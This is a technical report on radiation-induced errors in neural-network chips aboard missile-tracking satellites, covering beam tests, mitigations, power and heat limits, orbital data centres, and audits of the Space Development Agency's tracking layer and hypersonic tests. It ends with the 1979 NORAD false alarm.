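Laboratory scores come from models running on computers that work properly. In orbit, fast particles from the Sun, deep space and the Earth's radiation belts pass through the satellite and cause errors in its chips.

### What radiation does to a chip

A single particle can deposit enough charge in a memory cell to change a stored 0 to a 1, or a 1 to a 0. This bit flip does no lasting damage, and the cell works again once the computer rewrites it. Until then, the harm depends on which bit flipped. Suppose a neural network stores one of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, as the 8-bit integer 3. Flipping the lowest bit changes the weight to 2, which would rarely change the output, but flipping the highest bit changes it to −125, a much larger error.

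A particle can also cause a latch-up, in which a large current flows through an unintended path in the chip until the power is cut. This current can burn out the chip.

Slow damage comes from charge that builds up in the chip's insulating layers over months and years. Engineers measure the radiation dose in rads. In a Google proposal, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) estimate that a well-shielded chip in low orbit receives about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad over a five-year life.

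The rate of bit flips varies with orbit and solar weather. *Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) cites about 5 flips a day per 10 billion bits in low orbit and nine times as many in geosynchronous orbit. An extreme solar event can raise the geosynchronous rate to one flip a day per 100 bits. At these rates, the 2.5-megabyte aircraft detector designed for a nanosatellite would have one flip every 100 days in low orbit, but 200,000 a day in geosynchronous orbit during such an event.

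### Hardened and commercial processors

Manufacturers can harden a chip by making it from materials that resist radiation, or by adding circuits that catch and correct errors. Either way the chip costs more and usually runs slower. BAE Systems' RAD750, the hardened processor in NASA's Curiosity and Perseverance rovers, shows how large the gap can be. The table sets it beside Google's Trillium, a commercial AI chip for data centres, and Safe-NEureka, a recent design with duplicated circuits that exists only in simulation:

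| Processor | Operations a second | Power | Radiation tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD750 | About 266 million | 5 W | At least 200,000 rad |
| Safe-NEureka, duplicated mode | 242 billion | 0.24 W | About 0.2% of simulated faults changed the result |
| Trillium | 918 trillion | Not published | Memory errors from 2,000 rad |

The speeds are not strictly comparable, because the RAD750 can run any program while the other two mainly do the arithmetic that neural networks need. Even so, the gap is too large for any plausible adjustment to eliminate.

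*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules out radiation-hardened chips for affordable AI in orbit because they lag several generations behind current ones. But it reports that SpaceX's Starlink satellites use hardened versions of two fairly modern chips, the STM32V8 and the Versal. A military buyer with a smaller fleet and a larger budget per satellite has more reason to pay for hardened chips.

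In low orbit, the slow damage from accumulated radiation does not by itself require a hardened chip. Trillium's memory began to malfunction at nearly three times the expected five-year dose, and the rest of the chip still worked at 15,000 rad. Bit flips and crashes are more pressing problems. The case for hardening is stronger for satellites in medium orbit, which spend much of their time in the radiation belts.

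### Beam tests

To measure error rates, researchers place a running computer in the beam of a particle accelerator, which delivers years of radiation in minutes. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested Trillium and its host computer with protons. The last column converts their results to an orbit with 150 rad a year:

| Failure | Average dose per event | Expected frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong result with no warning | 17 rad | 9 a year |
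| Memory error detected but not corrected | 44 rad | 3 a year |
| Host crash caused by its memory | 400 rad | Once in 2.7 years |
| Host crash caused by its processor | 450 rad | Once in 3 years |

At these rates, about 70% of the AI chip's own errors were silent. The researchers estimate roughly one silent error in 3 million calculations, at one calculation a second, and consider that rate probably acceptable. During any given five minutes of missile warning, a chip has about a 1 in 12,000 chance of making a silent error. A hundred such chips running all year would produce more than two silent errors a day. Most would do no harm, because a false detection that appears in only one frame fails the persistence test.

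Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, recorded an error that routine health checks could miss. They irradiated a commercial board while it repeatedly sorted ten small photographs into categories. In one batch of 100 answers, the first 61 were correct and the next 39 were all "bird", although none of the photographs showed a bird. The answers kept arriving every 23 or 24 milliseconds. The program was running, the system log held no related message, the latest memory test had passed and the power readings were normal. A scheduled reload of the chip ended the observation, so nobody knows how long the error would have lasted.

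A missile detector stuck in this way could report the same false target in frame after frame, or report no target during a launch while every health check came back normal.

The team checked 6,200 answers and found 42 errors, which occurred in two episodes. Seven other failures stopped the work. Two needed a program restart, four needed a reboot or board reset, and one needed a recovery that included switching off the power. A reboot took about a minute, half the time the American Physical Society panel allows for deciding to intercept a Hwasong-18 missile and reaching it.

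These counts are too small to give a reliable error rate. Both episodes occurred at the two higher beam energies, where records of the answers survive for only 20 of the 49 batches. All nine failures happened under a wider beam that also struck the board's separate memory chip. But the researchers used the narrow beam first, so accumulated dose could also explain why the failures occurred only under the wider one.

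Radiation tests of FPGA-based neural network accelerators are still rare. *FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* (2025) reviews 47 papers, of which 15 discuss radiation. Only one research group had combined triplicated circuits with periodic refreshing, tested the design in a radiation beam and reported how often it failed.

### Simulated faults

*Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) notes that radiation beam tests are more realistic than simulations but reveal little about how an error spreads inside the chip. Other teams therefore inject errors into a simulated chip.

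Tedeschi and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations for each case, injecting one fault per run as the accelerator computed a single layer of a neural network. Without protection, 6.5% to 7.6% of the faults silently changed the layer's result. Faults in the control circuits mostly made the accelerator skip steps, so it finished with wrong numbers instead of hanging. Duplicating circuits cut the share of wrong results to 0.20% to 0.25%. A wrong number in one layer does not always change the network's final answer, so a smaller share of faults would alter a detection.

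*Scalable neural pushbroom architectures for real-time denoising of hyperspectral images onboard satellites* (Yi, Piccinini and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with the protection built in. The model removes noise from images that record dozens of wavelengths or more. It uses five small networks, each intended for its own accelerator, so that a satellite short of power can switch some of them off. A filter discards any network's contribution that varies too much across the image and combines the rest.

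The researchers then corrupted weights at random. Each network has 817,920 weights exposed to faults, so a fault rate of one in a million corrupts about four weights across the five networks and leaves nearly three networks faulty on average. The filter kept image quality close to what a perfect fault detector would achieve, although faulty networks became harder to recognise as the rate rose. Using five networks instead of one reduced image quality slightly. Without faults, the five scored 39.42 decibels, compared with 39.67 for a single network of the same total size.

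The design is promising, but the test assumes that radiation rarely hits the filter. The quality score also averages over the whole image, so it would barely change if the software erased a missile one pixel across. Yi and colleagues describe the software as fast enough for real time, but they measured 4.54 milliseconds per image line on a 15-watt Nvidia board, which is longer than the 4.34 milliseconds between lines.

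### Defences and their limits

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each word of data, commonly 8 check bits for every 64 bits, which can correct any single flipped bit and detect any two. Some memories correct the value they output but leave the stored bit flipped. The Zynq board's on-chip memory works this way, so if a second bit in the same word flipped, the memory could no longer correct the word.

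Periodic refresh, or scrubbing, prevents this by reading each word and writing back the corrected version. Without scrubbing, about two of the billion words in an 8-gigabyte memory would collect a second flip over five years at the low-orbit rate given above. With daily scrubbing, the chance of even one such word over the same period is about 1 in 850. At the rate of an extreme solar event, however, even scrubbing every minute would leave about 125 uncorrectable words each time. Scrubbing also doesn't help when a single particle flips several neighbouring bits at once.

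A watchdog is a timer that restarts the computer if the program stops reporting to it. It catches hangs, but it would have missed the fault in the board that kept answering "bird", because that program was still reporting. Memon and colleagues recommend checking the answers themselves. One simple way is to feed the detector a stored image with a known target every few seconds, which quickly exposes a stuck output.

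Other methods limit the damage from an uncorrected bit flip. Software can cut off any value outside the range seen in normal operation, which would catch many errors like the change from 3 to −125. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) describes training a network to tolerate random bit flips.

The strongest general defence is to do the work more than once. Two copies can reveal an error by disagreeing, after which the computer repeats the calculation. Three can outvote one. If each is right with probability p, all three are right with probability p³ and exactly two with probability 3p²(1 − p), so the majority is right with probability:

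3p² − 2p³

A majority vote among three units that are each right 99% of the time is right 99.97% of the time, so the failure rate falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3,400. This holds only if the units fail independently and the voting circuit works. If a tenth of each unit's failures have a cause that affects all three at once, the vote is right 99.88% of the time, and failures are about four times as common as with fully independent failures.

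Voting does not protect against a flawed model, because three copies of a detector that misses a certain glider will all miss it. Even three different models may miss the same objects if they were trained on the same images.

Copies also take up space and slow processing. Duplication cut Safe-NEureka's speed by 48%. The same loss would increase the low-orbit video detector's processing time for a 4-million-pixel frame from seven seconds to more than 13. Tedeschi and colleagues let the chip switch duplication off for less critical work, but missile detection is unlikely to qualify.

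### Power and heat

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Infrastructure in Space*, ran commercial computers for about four months on BUPT-1, a small Chinese research satellite orbiting at about 490 km. They observed no radiation errors. This is limited evidence of reliability, because zero errors in four months is statistically compatible with a rate of up to nine a year, and silent errors go unnoticed unless someone checks the output.

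Heat stopped processing twice. There is no air in orbit to carry heat away, so a satellite can only radiate it. One AI accelerator at full load took about nine hours to warm the shared metal surface to its 30 °C limit, while two running together took 40 minutes. The operating system ended the first task at about 50 minutes, and the satellite switched off the second accelerator at 110 minutes.

Batteries also limit onboard computing, since a satellite in low orbit usually spends part of each circuit in the Earth's shadow. Days of continuous computing raised the average battery discharge on BUPT-1 from 16% to 35%, above the design limit of 30%. Even an increase from 25% to 30% shortens the battery's life by about a quarter.

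A civil satellite can postpone its computing until it is cool and in sunlight, but missile detection has to run all the time. Its designers must therefore size the processor for the load the satellite can sustain, not by the chip's advertised peak speed. Li, Zhang and colleagues also show how to save a long calculation before an overheated computer shuts down and resume it later. That suits video analysis, but a boosting missile would be gone by the time the calculation resumed.

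Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that the solar panels of a recent Starlink satellite supply 28 kilowatts, compared with 0.8 kilowatts for a smaller OneWeb satellite. Nearly all the electricity that computers use becomes heat, which the satellite must radiate away. A perfectly black panel at 30 °C radiates about 480 watts per square metre from each face, so getting rid of 28 kilowatts takes nearly 60 square metres of radiating surface, and more in sunlight.

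### Data centres in orbit

Several companies propose putting data centers in orbit. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Data Centers in Space Could Enable Golden Dome* lists Google, which plans test satellites for 2027, and SpaceX, which wants permission for a constellation of up to a million satellites. Nvidia, Blue Origin, OpenAI and the start-up Starcloud have also promoted the idea. SpaceX's planned AI satellite is called Starmind, according to Ali (2026) in *Space Is Coming for Silicon*.

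Far less hardware has flown. Hewlett Packard Enterprise has run commercial computers on the International Space Station, and in November 2025 Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. Neither is a data centre, and Wainscott-Sargent (2026) reports in *Are Orbital Data Centers the Next Frontier of AI Infrastructure?* that experts disagree about whether orbital data centres are an opportunity or hype.

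James O'Brien, who heads the satellite communications division at US Space Command, was asked whether Golden Dome would require computing in space and answered, "I can't see it without it." He argues that anything that reduces latency is critical to the mission. That is a good reason to put some computing in orbit, but satellites already achieve most of the reduction by sending tracks instead of images. Fusing tracks in orbit would reduce latency further, but 1,000 tracks, at 100 bytes each and one update a second, come to only 0.1 megabytes a second. Ordinary onboard processors can probably handle that without an orbital data centre.

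The published designs also fit the mission poorly. Google's example is a cluster of 81 satellites within a kilometre of its centre, with neighbours 100 to 200 metres apart. This spacing helps the satellites share data but also makes them easier to attack. The cluster's orbit follows the line between day and night to stay in sunlight, which means longer delays to some places on the ground. The economics depend on launch prices falling to about $200 a kilogram by the mid-2030s, years after Golden Dome is supposed to have its first capability in 2028. Reaching that price would take around 180 flights a year of SpaceX's Starship rocket.

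Airforce Technology's *Sensor to shooter* (2026) presents orbital data centres as direct successors to Brilliant Pebbles and observes that SpaceX is building nearly every layer of the new shield. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because the Pebbles were self-contained and losing one would hardly have affected the others. A data centre would concentrate the computing again, and relying on one company for most layers could spread a single design fault through all of them.

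### Nuclear explosions and lost contact

On 9 July 1962 the United States set off a 1.4-megaton nuclear weapon about 400 km above the Pacific, in a test named Starfish Prime. The communications satellite Telstar 1 was launched the next day and failed within months, largely because of radiation. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Revives Nuclear Anti-Satellite Weapons Concerns*, an opinion article, warns that today's growing constellations could fail the same way.

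The X-rays from a nuclear explosion in space damage satellites in direct view of it. Electrons from the bomb's debris do more widespread harm, because the Earth's magnetic field traps them and satellites in low orbit fly through them repeatedly for months or longer. If this raised the dose behind a satellite's shielding a hundredfold, to 15,000 rad a year, Trillium's memory would reach 2,000 rad, the dose at which its problems start, in seven weeks. A RAD750 would take 13 years to reach its rated limit. Hardened processors would therefore be much more useful in a nuclear war than in peacetime, if the sensors and solar panels also survived.

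Having hundreds of satellites gives little protection against trapped electrons, which would wear out many of them at the same time. The electrons would also damage the attacker's own satellites in low orbit, which may deter China and Russia more than it deters North Korea.

Attacks on individual satellites would weaken tracking before they ended warning. If four satellites normally see a launch and an attack disables half the constellation at random, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the four survives, which is enough for a warning, but only a 69% chance that at least two survive, which is the minimum for a three-dimensional track.

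If the ground stations were lost, the satellites could still pass two-dimensional tracks over any working links. But in the early tranches fusion would stop, so the system would no longer produce data good enough to aim a weapon.

Satellites that lose contact also have to recover from faults by themselves. On BUPT-2, a sister of BUPT-1, software undoes a failed update in about 36 seconds without waiting for the ground. Li, Zhang and colleagues calculate that sending a complete image-analysis program at 200 kilobits a second takes 10.7 hours, or about two weeks of short passes over a ground station, although a small correction takes seconds. Military links are probably faster. If a model misses a new type of missile, returning to an older version won't help, and the correction has to come from the ground.

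## Tests in orbit and audits of the tracking satellites

A processor that survives radiation and heat still has to work with a particular sensor, a moving satellite and a communications link. Engineers can fully test that combination only in orbit. Civil satellites have run neural networks in orbit since 2020. The Space Development Agency's first tracking satellites have recorded real missiles, but for nearly two years computers on the ground had to find the missiles in those recordings, a day or more after launch.

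### Civil satellites with neural networks

The European Space Agency's PhiSat-1, launched in 2020, carried a neural network called CloudScout to detect clouds, so that the satellite could avoid sending down images that were mostly cloud. Thind, Mwangi and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing the Added Value of Onboard Earth Observation Processing* that the network ran on Intel's Myriad 2, a low-power commercial chip. They also list later missions, including one that detects fires in real time, but describe most of them as technology demonstrations rather than services with regular users.

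CogniSAT-6, a satellite little bigger than a shoebox, launched in March 2024 with a newer version of the chip. In *Demonstrating Onboard Inference for Earth Science Applications*, Zilberstein, Candela and colleagues (2025) describe networks that mark clouds, surface water, and hot spots such as wildfires and volcanoes. The team tested the networks and chip on the ground before the flight. On test images, the networks classified 97.5% of pixels correctly for clouds, 87.3% for water and 99.9% for hot spots, and the chip took about half a second per image.

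The network got only 0.12% of pixels wrong when it detected hot spots, but that error rate would be poor for missiles. The published figures imply that hot pixels filled about 4% of the test images, whereas a missile would cover only a few pixels of a 4-million-pixel frame. At the same error rate, 4,800 pixels in that frame would be wrong. The score also partly measures how well the network reproduces a simple rule, because the researchers labelled the hot spots with brightness thresholds and people then checked the labels.

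CogniSAT-6 has also acted on its own analysis. *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on the CogniSAT-6 Spacecraft* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025) describes how a satellite can photograph the ground ahead, look for clouds, and decide where to point its camera when it passes overhead. CogniSAT-6 had done this in orbit by July 2025, according to *Real-Time Instrument Planning and Perception for Novel Measurements of Dynamic Phenomena* (2025). That paper also reports a large gain in the value of volcano measurements, but the flight covered only cloud avoidance.

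A satellite 500 km up with its camera tilted 45 degrees forward passes over the area it photographed about 70 seconds after taking the image. In that time it has to analyse the image, choose a target and turn, and it may have no ground station in view. Doing all this in time is good evidence that a cheap satellite can cue itself. A missile tracker has to do the same job faster, while its target moves at several kilometres a second.

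Italy's IRIDE programme aims to offer a public service that uses onboard processing to map burnt land. Thind and colleagues give a target of minutes to hours for the first information, compared with days for the existing European fire service. The team was still working to add a burnt-area model to the service. The service relies on outside monitoring systems to report a fire, then processes new images of the area.

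The smallest burn scar that IRIDE is meant to map covers three hectares, or more than 3,300 pixels at a resolution of about 3 metres. The scar has a shape and a texture and will still be there on the next pass, whereas a missile is a moving dot that disappears within minutes, and its owner may try to disguise it. Mistakes are also far less serious in civil work, where the failure of a cloud filter means losing a photograph.

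### Blackjack and China's computing satellites

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called Blackjack in 2018 to show that cheap satellites in low orbit could do military work. Its satellites were to carry Pit Boss, a computer that would process sensor data and divide tasks among the satellites without waiting for operators. DARPA had planned up to 20 satellites but launched only four, in June 2023. It has not published enough about them to show how well Pit Boss worked.

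In May 2025 two Chinese organisations, the research institute Zhejiang Lab and the company ADA Space, launched much faster processors on the first 12 satellites of their Three-Body Computing Constellation. The developers say each satellite can perform up to 744 trillion operations a second, not far below the peak speed of Google's Trillium chip. A satellite may be unable to sustain its rated speed, as the overheating on BUPT-1 showed. The announced uses are civil, and fast processors are not evidence that the satellites can track missiles, which also requires a suitable infrared sensor and software that can cope with clutter.

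### What Tranche 0 recorded

The SDA launched eight demonstration tracking satellites, built by SpaceX and L3Harris, between April 2023 and February 2024. According to GAO, the SDA had planned a final combined test in which the satellites would detect threats such as hypersonic weapons without a cue, start tracks, and send them to the ground through the SDA's communications satellites. By July 2024, it had replaced this test with smaller demonstrations, partly because calibrating the satellites took longer than expected.

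In these demonstrations, an operator ran a script that told a satellite to record for ten minutes. The satellite then sent the raw recording to the ground, with only two stations to receive it and no laser network to relay it. The SDA told GAO that this took several days, while Derek Tournear, then the agency's director, said one to two days (Albon 2024, *Space Development Agency satellites poised to track first missile test*). Either delay is far longer than an ICBM's flight, which lasts about 30 minutes.

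Tournear explained that the agency wanted as much raw data as possible from a demonstration, which is reasonable. But some of the satellites also had no alternative to sending raw data. The infrared sensor contractor told GAO that it had launched its satellites without the onboard processing software to meet the launch date. The first satellite received the software in March 2025, when it had been in orbit for nearly two years.

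A key goal of Tranche 0 had been to compare onboard processing with processing on the ground. By the time the software arrived, contractors had already ordered materials for the next two tranches, so it was too late to apply any lesson that required different hardware. The contractor did learn something from the raw data, but faults in other parts of the satellites and the few opportunities to send data to the ground limited how much.

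In September 2024, six months before the upload, Tournear said that Tranche 0 had met all its demonstration targets. Albon (2024) reports in *Space Development Agency's first satellites demo key capabilities* that the satellites had observed various missile and rocket launches, including SpaceX's Starship, but not yet an American hypersonic test. An SDA official told GAO that the satellites had followed a short-range ballistic missile into its terminal phase.

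These observations are evidence that a sensor in low orbit can distinguish missiles from the Earth behind them, which sceptics had doubted. The ballistic missile is the more convincing example, because Starship is the most powerful rocket ever flown and its plume is easy to detect. Neither example shows that a satellite could have found the target and formed a track by itself in time to be useful.

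The recordings are also weak evidence about false alarms, because the operators chose when to record. The Missile Defense Agency moved some of its test launches so that the satellites would be overhead. If the SDA made 100 ten-minute recordings and found no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per 100 recordings, or about four a day from one satellite watching continuously.

### Two prototypes and three hypersonic tests

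The Missile Defense Agency has tested a more specialised design, the Hypersonic and Ballistic Tracking Space Sensor (HBTSS). Its two prototype satellites, one from L3Harris and one from Northrop Grumman, are meant to produce tracks of fire-control quality. They launched on 14 February 2024 on the same rocket as the last four Tranche 0 tracking satellites, according to the agency's *MDA, SDA Confirm Successful Launch* (2024).

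The next table shows three tests that involved the satellites. It draws on Inside Defense, DVIDS's *Navy Warfare Center Facilitates First Hypersonic Test Bed Flight Experiment* (2024), the Missile Defense Agency's *MDA and Navy accomplish next step in Hypersonic Missile Defense* (2025), and the chapter *Missile Defense System (MDS)* by DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office.

| Date | Target | Reported role of HBTSS | Interception |
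|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2024 | Test vehicle on a research rocket from Virginia | Observed the vehicle's path | None |
| January 2025 | Second test vehicle, also launched by rocket | One satellite observed it | None |
| 24 March 2025 | Manoeuvring hypersonic target, air-launched near Hawaii | Collected data | Simulated |

Before the June 2024 flight, Lieutenant General Heath Collins, the head of the Missile Defense Agency, said that both sensors would track the target and show how they could "close the fire control loop", according to Defense Daily. Initial reports after the flight said only that HBTSS had observed the vehicle's trajectory and that the agency would spend several weeks assessing the data. Observing a trajectory does not by itself show that the track was good enough for fire control.

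In its entry for January 2025, DOT&E mentions only one HBTSS satellite. If the other did not detect the target, the two satellites could not have produced a three-dimensional track. DOT&E did not observe this test.

The March 2025 test, called FTX-40, came closest to a complete kill chain. A C-17 transport aircraft released the target, and the destroyer USS Pinckney tracked it and simulated an engagement. TWZ's *SM-6 Missile Closer To Proving Hypersonic Weapon Intercept Capability* confirms that the ship did not fire an interceptor. The Missile Defense Agency said data from space went through fire-control processing and on to the ship.

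Accounts of the test differ on the satellites' role. Sandia Lab News, published by the laboratory that developed the target, says that the ship detected and tracked it using data from space. DOT&E, which observed the test, credits the ship's Aegis combat system and does not mention satellites in its entry. Both accounts could be right, since Aegis can combine outside data with its own radar data. But the Missile Defense Agency's announcement gives no tracking error or delay, and does not separate the satellites' contribution from the radar's.

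The simulated engagement was still useful because the target was real. The ship had to track a manoeuvring object, and the software had to calculate a shot in the time available. The test did not show whether a real interceptor would find and hit the target. The simulated result depended on a computer model, and DOT&E reports that significant gaps remain in the independent checking of missile-defence models. The Missile Defense Agency planned a later test with a live interception of the same kind of target.

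By April 2026 the claims had become stronger. L3Harris' *Proven On Orbit* (2026) said that its prototype had proved it could provide fire-control-quality tracking of hypersonic threats. In written testimony to Congress, Collins (2026) also called the system's capabilities "proven". These claims may be right, and the government has ways to check them. The Missile Defense Agency knows where its own targets flew, so it can compare the satellites' tracks with the true path, and DOT&E planned a classified assessment of the wider missile-defence system for February 2026. But L3Harris was advertising its own product, and the public record does not give the size of the tracking errors or show an interception that relied on an HBTSS track.

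Success with a few known targets would also leave doubts about performance against others. DOT&E warns that adversaries develop new missiles faster than the Pentagon develops targets that imitate them. In December 2024, DOT&E rejected a version of the Missile Defense Agency's test plan because future flight tests had too few resources. Telling warheads from decoys is a separate problem, and Collins does not expect to launch prototypes of a satellite designed to do this until 2029.

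### What the auditors found

The HBTSS results come from two specialised prototypes, but the Tracking Layer needs many satellites from several companies to work together. GAO's January 2026 audit is the fullest public account of whether they can. GAO staff examined contractors' schedules and risk documents, visited seven contractor sites, and interviewed test officials and officials from three of the military commands that would use the data.

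GAO concluded that the SDA and its contractors had not yet demonstrated the timely and accurate tracks needed against hypersonic weapons, either the two-dimensional tracks formed in orbit or the three-dimensional ones formed on the ground. Tranche 1 would also be the agency's first attempt to detect launches without an operator telling the satellite to look. Officials from the Pentagon's testing organisations were particularly concerned about clutter, because earlier warning satellites had looked for brighter objects.

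The sensors add some risk. Each tranche uses larger detector chips, which are hard to make because they have to stay perfectly flat. Manufacturers can join smaller chips together instead, but this leaves gaps in the view. A dim target would disappear while crossing a gap, and the software would have to recognise it when it reappeared.

GAO also found that the SDA had overstated how ready its technology was. Engineers rate readiness from 1, for a basic principle, to 9, for a system proven in real missions. GAO considers satellite technology mature at level 6, when a prototype has worked in a relevant environment. The SDA said its tracking satellites had reached level 6 before Tranche 1 began and level 7 before Tranche 2. But L3Harris was still demonstrating its Tranche 0 design in orbit, and three other contractors had not demonstrated a tracking satellite in low orbit before those tranches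 began.

In another assessment, the SDA rated the Tranche 2 satellites as more mature than those of Tranche 1, although their design and development were further behind. Part of the problem is that the agency gives the whole satellite a single rating, which can hide an immature component. For example, one Tranche 1 contractor rated its flight software at only level 4 when the programme started. It planned to reach level 6 by a major design review but did not, and had to do extra work.

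Raytheon's withdrawal shows how difficult autonomous operation can be. In February 2023 the SDA hired the company to build seven more Tranche 1 satellites, with $250 million of extra funding for coverage of the Indo-Pacific. By the end of the year Raytheon had asked to end the contract. Its representatives told GAO that they had understood how to detect and track missiles but had underestimated the rest of the work, including operating a satellite without the ground when it loses its network connection. The additional work required far more software than planned, and the company did not believe it could finish in time.

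Raytheon had an interest in blaming the job's complexity instead of its own planning. Even so, giving up most of a contract is stronger evidence of difficulty than asking for more money. The SDA replied that losing the seven satellites did not affect the capability it had promised for Tranche 1, because they were an addition to its basic plan.

Laser links between satellites were another weakness. By July 2025 only two of the four Tranche 0 contractors, SpaceX and York, had shown that satellites from different companies could form a laser link in space, and both used terminals from the same supplier. The Tranche 1 contracts rely on several other suppliers whose terminals had never made a link in orbit. If some of these terminals fail to connect, tracks will have to take longer routes to the ground, which could cancel out the time saved by onboard processing.

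The ground system, which General Dynamics is building, was also late. It has to exchange data with five separate systems from the satellite contractors, and the company reported mismatches between them. General Dynamics had planned to reuse existing software, but that software did not meet the Pentagon's cybersecurity rules, and the company's estimate for the resulting work rose from $743,000 to $6.8 million. Ground testing was still incomplete when the first Tranche 1 satellites launched. The ground system turns two-dimensional tracks into three-dimensional ones, so its delays affect fire control more than warning.

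Many of these problems stem from the schedule. The SDA awards contracts for a new tranche every two years, whatever the earlier satellites have achieved. One contractor told GAO that this pace led it to use "band-aid" fixes and leave the underlying faults for a later tranche. Officials at the military commands said nobody had asked them for feedback on the Tranche 0 tracking demonstrations, and some Pentagon agencies learned about the programme's progress from the SDA's social media posts.

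### The agency's reply

According to Breaking Defense's *SDA must be 'more realistic' about real risks* (2026), the SDA disputed many of the audit's details but said it would take up the recommendations. Its main technical evidence is that Tranche 0 contractors have repeatedly suppressed clutter from low orbit. The agency has not published how many targets they tried, in what weather, or how many they missed.

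GAO notes that several Tranche 1 and Tranche 2 contractors buy their infrared sensors and clutter-suppression software from the same supplier, which helps the SDA because lessons from Tranche 0 can carry over. But satellites from different companies may then share the same false alarms.

The audit also has limits, since GAO did not test any sensors and much of its evidence dates from mid-2025. A capability that the SDA had not demonstrated by then may still work. But the Pentagon accepted five of GAO's six recommendations and part of the other. One it accepted was to assess the readiness of new critical technologies in each tranche, starting with Tranche 3, which suggests that the existing ratings were not good enough.

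### Launches and orders up to late 2026

The first 21 Tranche 1 satellites launched in September 2025, about a year late. The SDA expected them to be useful to commanders within four to six months, according to Albon (2025), in *Space Development Agency launches first operational satellites*. Launches later paused. Scully (2026), in *SpaceX Rocket Delivers Satellites for Military's New Missile Warning/Tracking System*, reported that they resumed from California in July 2026.

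Space Daily's *On July 16, 2026, a Falcon 9 carried 21 more satellites* (2026) reported 63 communications satellites in orbit, half of the planned total. It described the laser network between them as still "dark and unproven" ten months after the first launch. This fits with the SDA director's statement in August, reported by Jewett (2026) in *SDA Director Says Constellation's Tranche 1 Checkouts Progressing Faster*, that tests of the satellites launched in July were going much faster, after a slow start.

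These 63 satellites relay data, so testing them shows how well the network functions but not whether the sensors can find missiles. The SDA planned to start launching the Tranche 1 tracking satellites in April 2025, then postponed this to the autumn. Contractors' schedules had shown in June 2024 that they would miss the original date, yet a month later the agency told GAO that the launches were on time, so its later forecasts deserve some caution. After launch, the satellites also need calibration, which took longer than expected in Tranche 0.

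In December 2025, the month before GAO published its audit, the SDA awarded contracts worth about $3.5 billion for 72 Tranche 3 tracking satellites. In July 2026 it ordered 36 more for up to $1.75 billion (Dinner, *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion*, 2026). The July order went to L3Harris and Sierra Space (Aviation Week, *SDA Taps L3Harris, Sierra Space For Additional Tracking Layer Sats*, 2026). Both orders come to about $49 million per satellite.

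The orders show that the government is committed to the programme, but not that the satellites work. Early design milestones do not show this either. Aviation Week's *L3Harris Completes Initial Design For SDA Tranche 3 Tracking Sats* (2026) reports that L3Harris passed a preliminary design review for 18 satellites, but such a review does not test satellites in orbit.

In July, Novelly (2026) reported in *Space Development Agency resumes key satellite launches after delays, watchdog criticisms* that Congress might dissolve the agency into the Space Force. A merger could bring closer oversight, but it might also slow an organisation whose main strength was meant to be speed.

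### The Golden Dome tests of summer 2026

Golden Dome's first large tests concentrated on the software and communications that link sensors to weapons. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the programme's vice director, said in August that the tests were designed to validate software and "sensor-to-shooter linkages" that differ from today's, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). These linkages let one system's weapon use another system's sensor. Gibson also said the locations and distances were the largest the military had tried.

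Companies with contracts attended the two tests, one of which was at White Sands in June, as did companies whose products are not yet part of any official programme. Gibson said that this rarely happens in military testing and called their involvement "incredibly valuable". However, the companies hope to sell equipment to the programme, so their presence does not replace oversight by independent testers.

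Even with simulated targets, a test of this kind can show whether a message reaches the right weapon in a usable format and how long it takes to arrive. It may also find faults that would otherwise appear only in a war. But a link can deliver a wrong track as quickly as a right one, so a successful test would not make up for the missing evidence about sensors and clutter. In their published remarks, the officials do not say whether tracking satellites took part, what delays the tests measured, or what failed. Gibson said the programme wanted to "learn where failure is". That is a good aim for a test, and a list of the failures found would be more informative than general praise.

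Announcements about the orbital interceptors also went further than the evidence. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in August that General Guetlein had told a conference that all 12 competitors had passed the first of their four milestones. He also said that he had not yet seen the results and was relying on what he had heard from Space Systems Command. The first milestone does not require a demonstration in space.

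Gibson promised "bigger and more complex" tests over the following year if Congress provides the money. Collins plans tests at least once a quarter and a 2027 demonstration on the US east coast called Project Maverick, which is meant to track and engage hypersonic gliders by fusing data from elevated sensors. If the Missile Defense Agency fires a real interceptor and publishes how much of the track came from satellites, the result would show much more about fire control from space than FTX-40 did.

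## Accidents and false alarms in automated missile warning and defence

Computers have helped run missile warning since the 1960s and missile defence since the 1970s. Official inquiries into their failures describe what the machine reported, how much time the crew had, and why people believed or doubted the report. Equivalent details about today's satellites remain secret.

### Test data and a faulty chip at NORAD

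NORAD, the US-Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America, gathers satellite and radar data at its headquarters in Colorado. In 1979 it sent its analysis to other command posts, including those of the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

On 9 November 1979, screens at all three sites showed a mass Soviet attack. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) attributes this to test data that had entered the live warning computers. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, without the president aboard. The attack looked realistic because it came from software written to simulate one. Crews could recognise it as false because the satellites and radars had detected no launches. This took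 six minutes according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015), but three according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*.

Nobody established exactly how the data got into the live system. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that months of testing had failed to reproduce the fault, and left open whether a person, the computer or both had caused it. NORAD then got a separate $16 million test site so that engineers no longer had to test software on the live computers.

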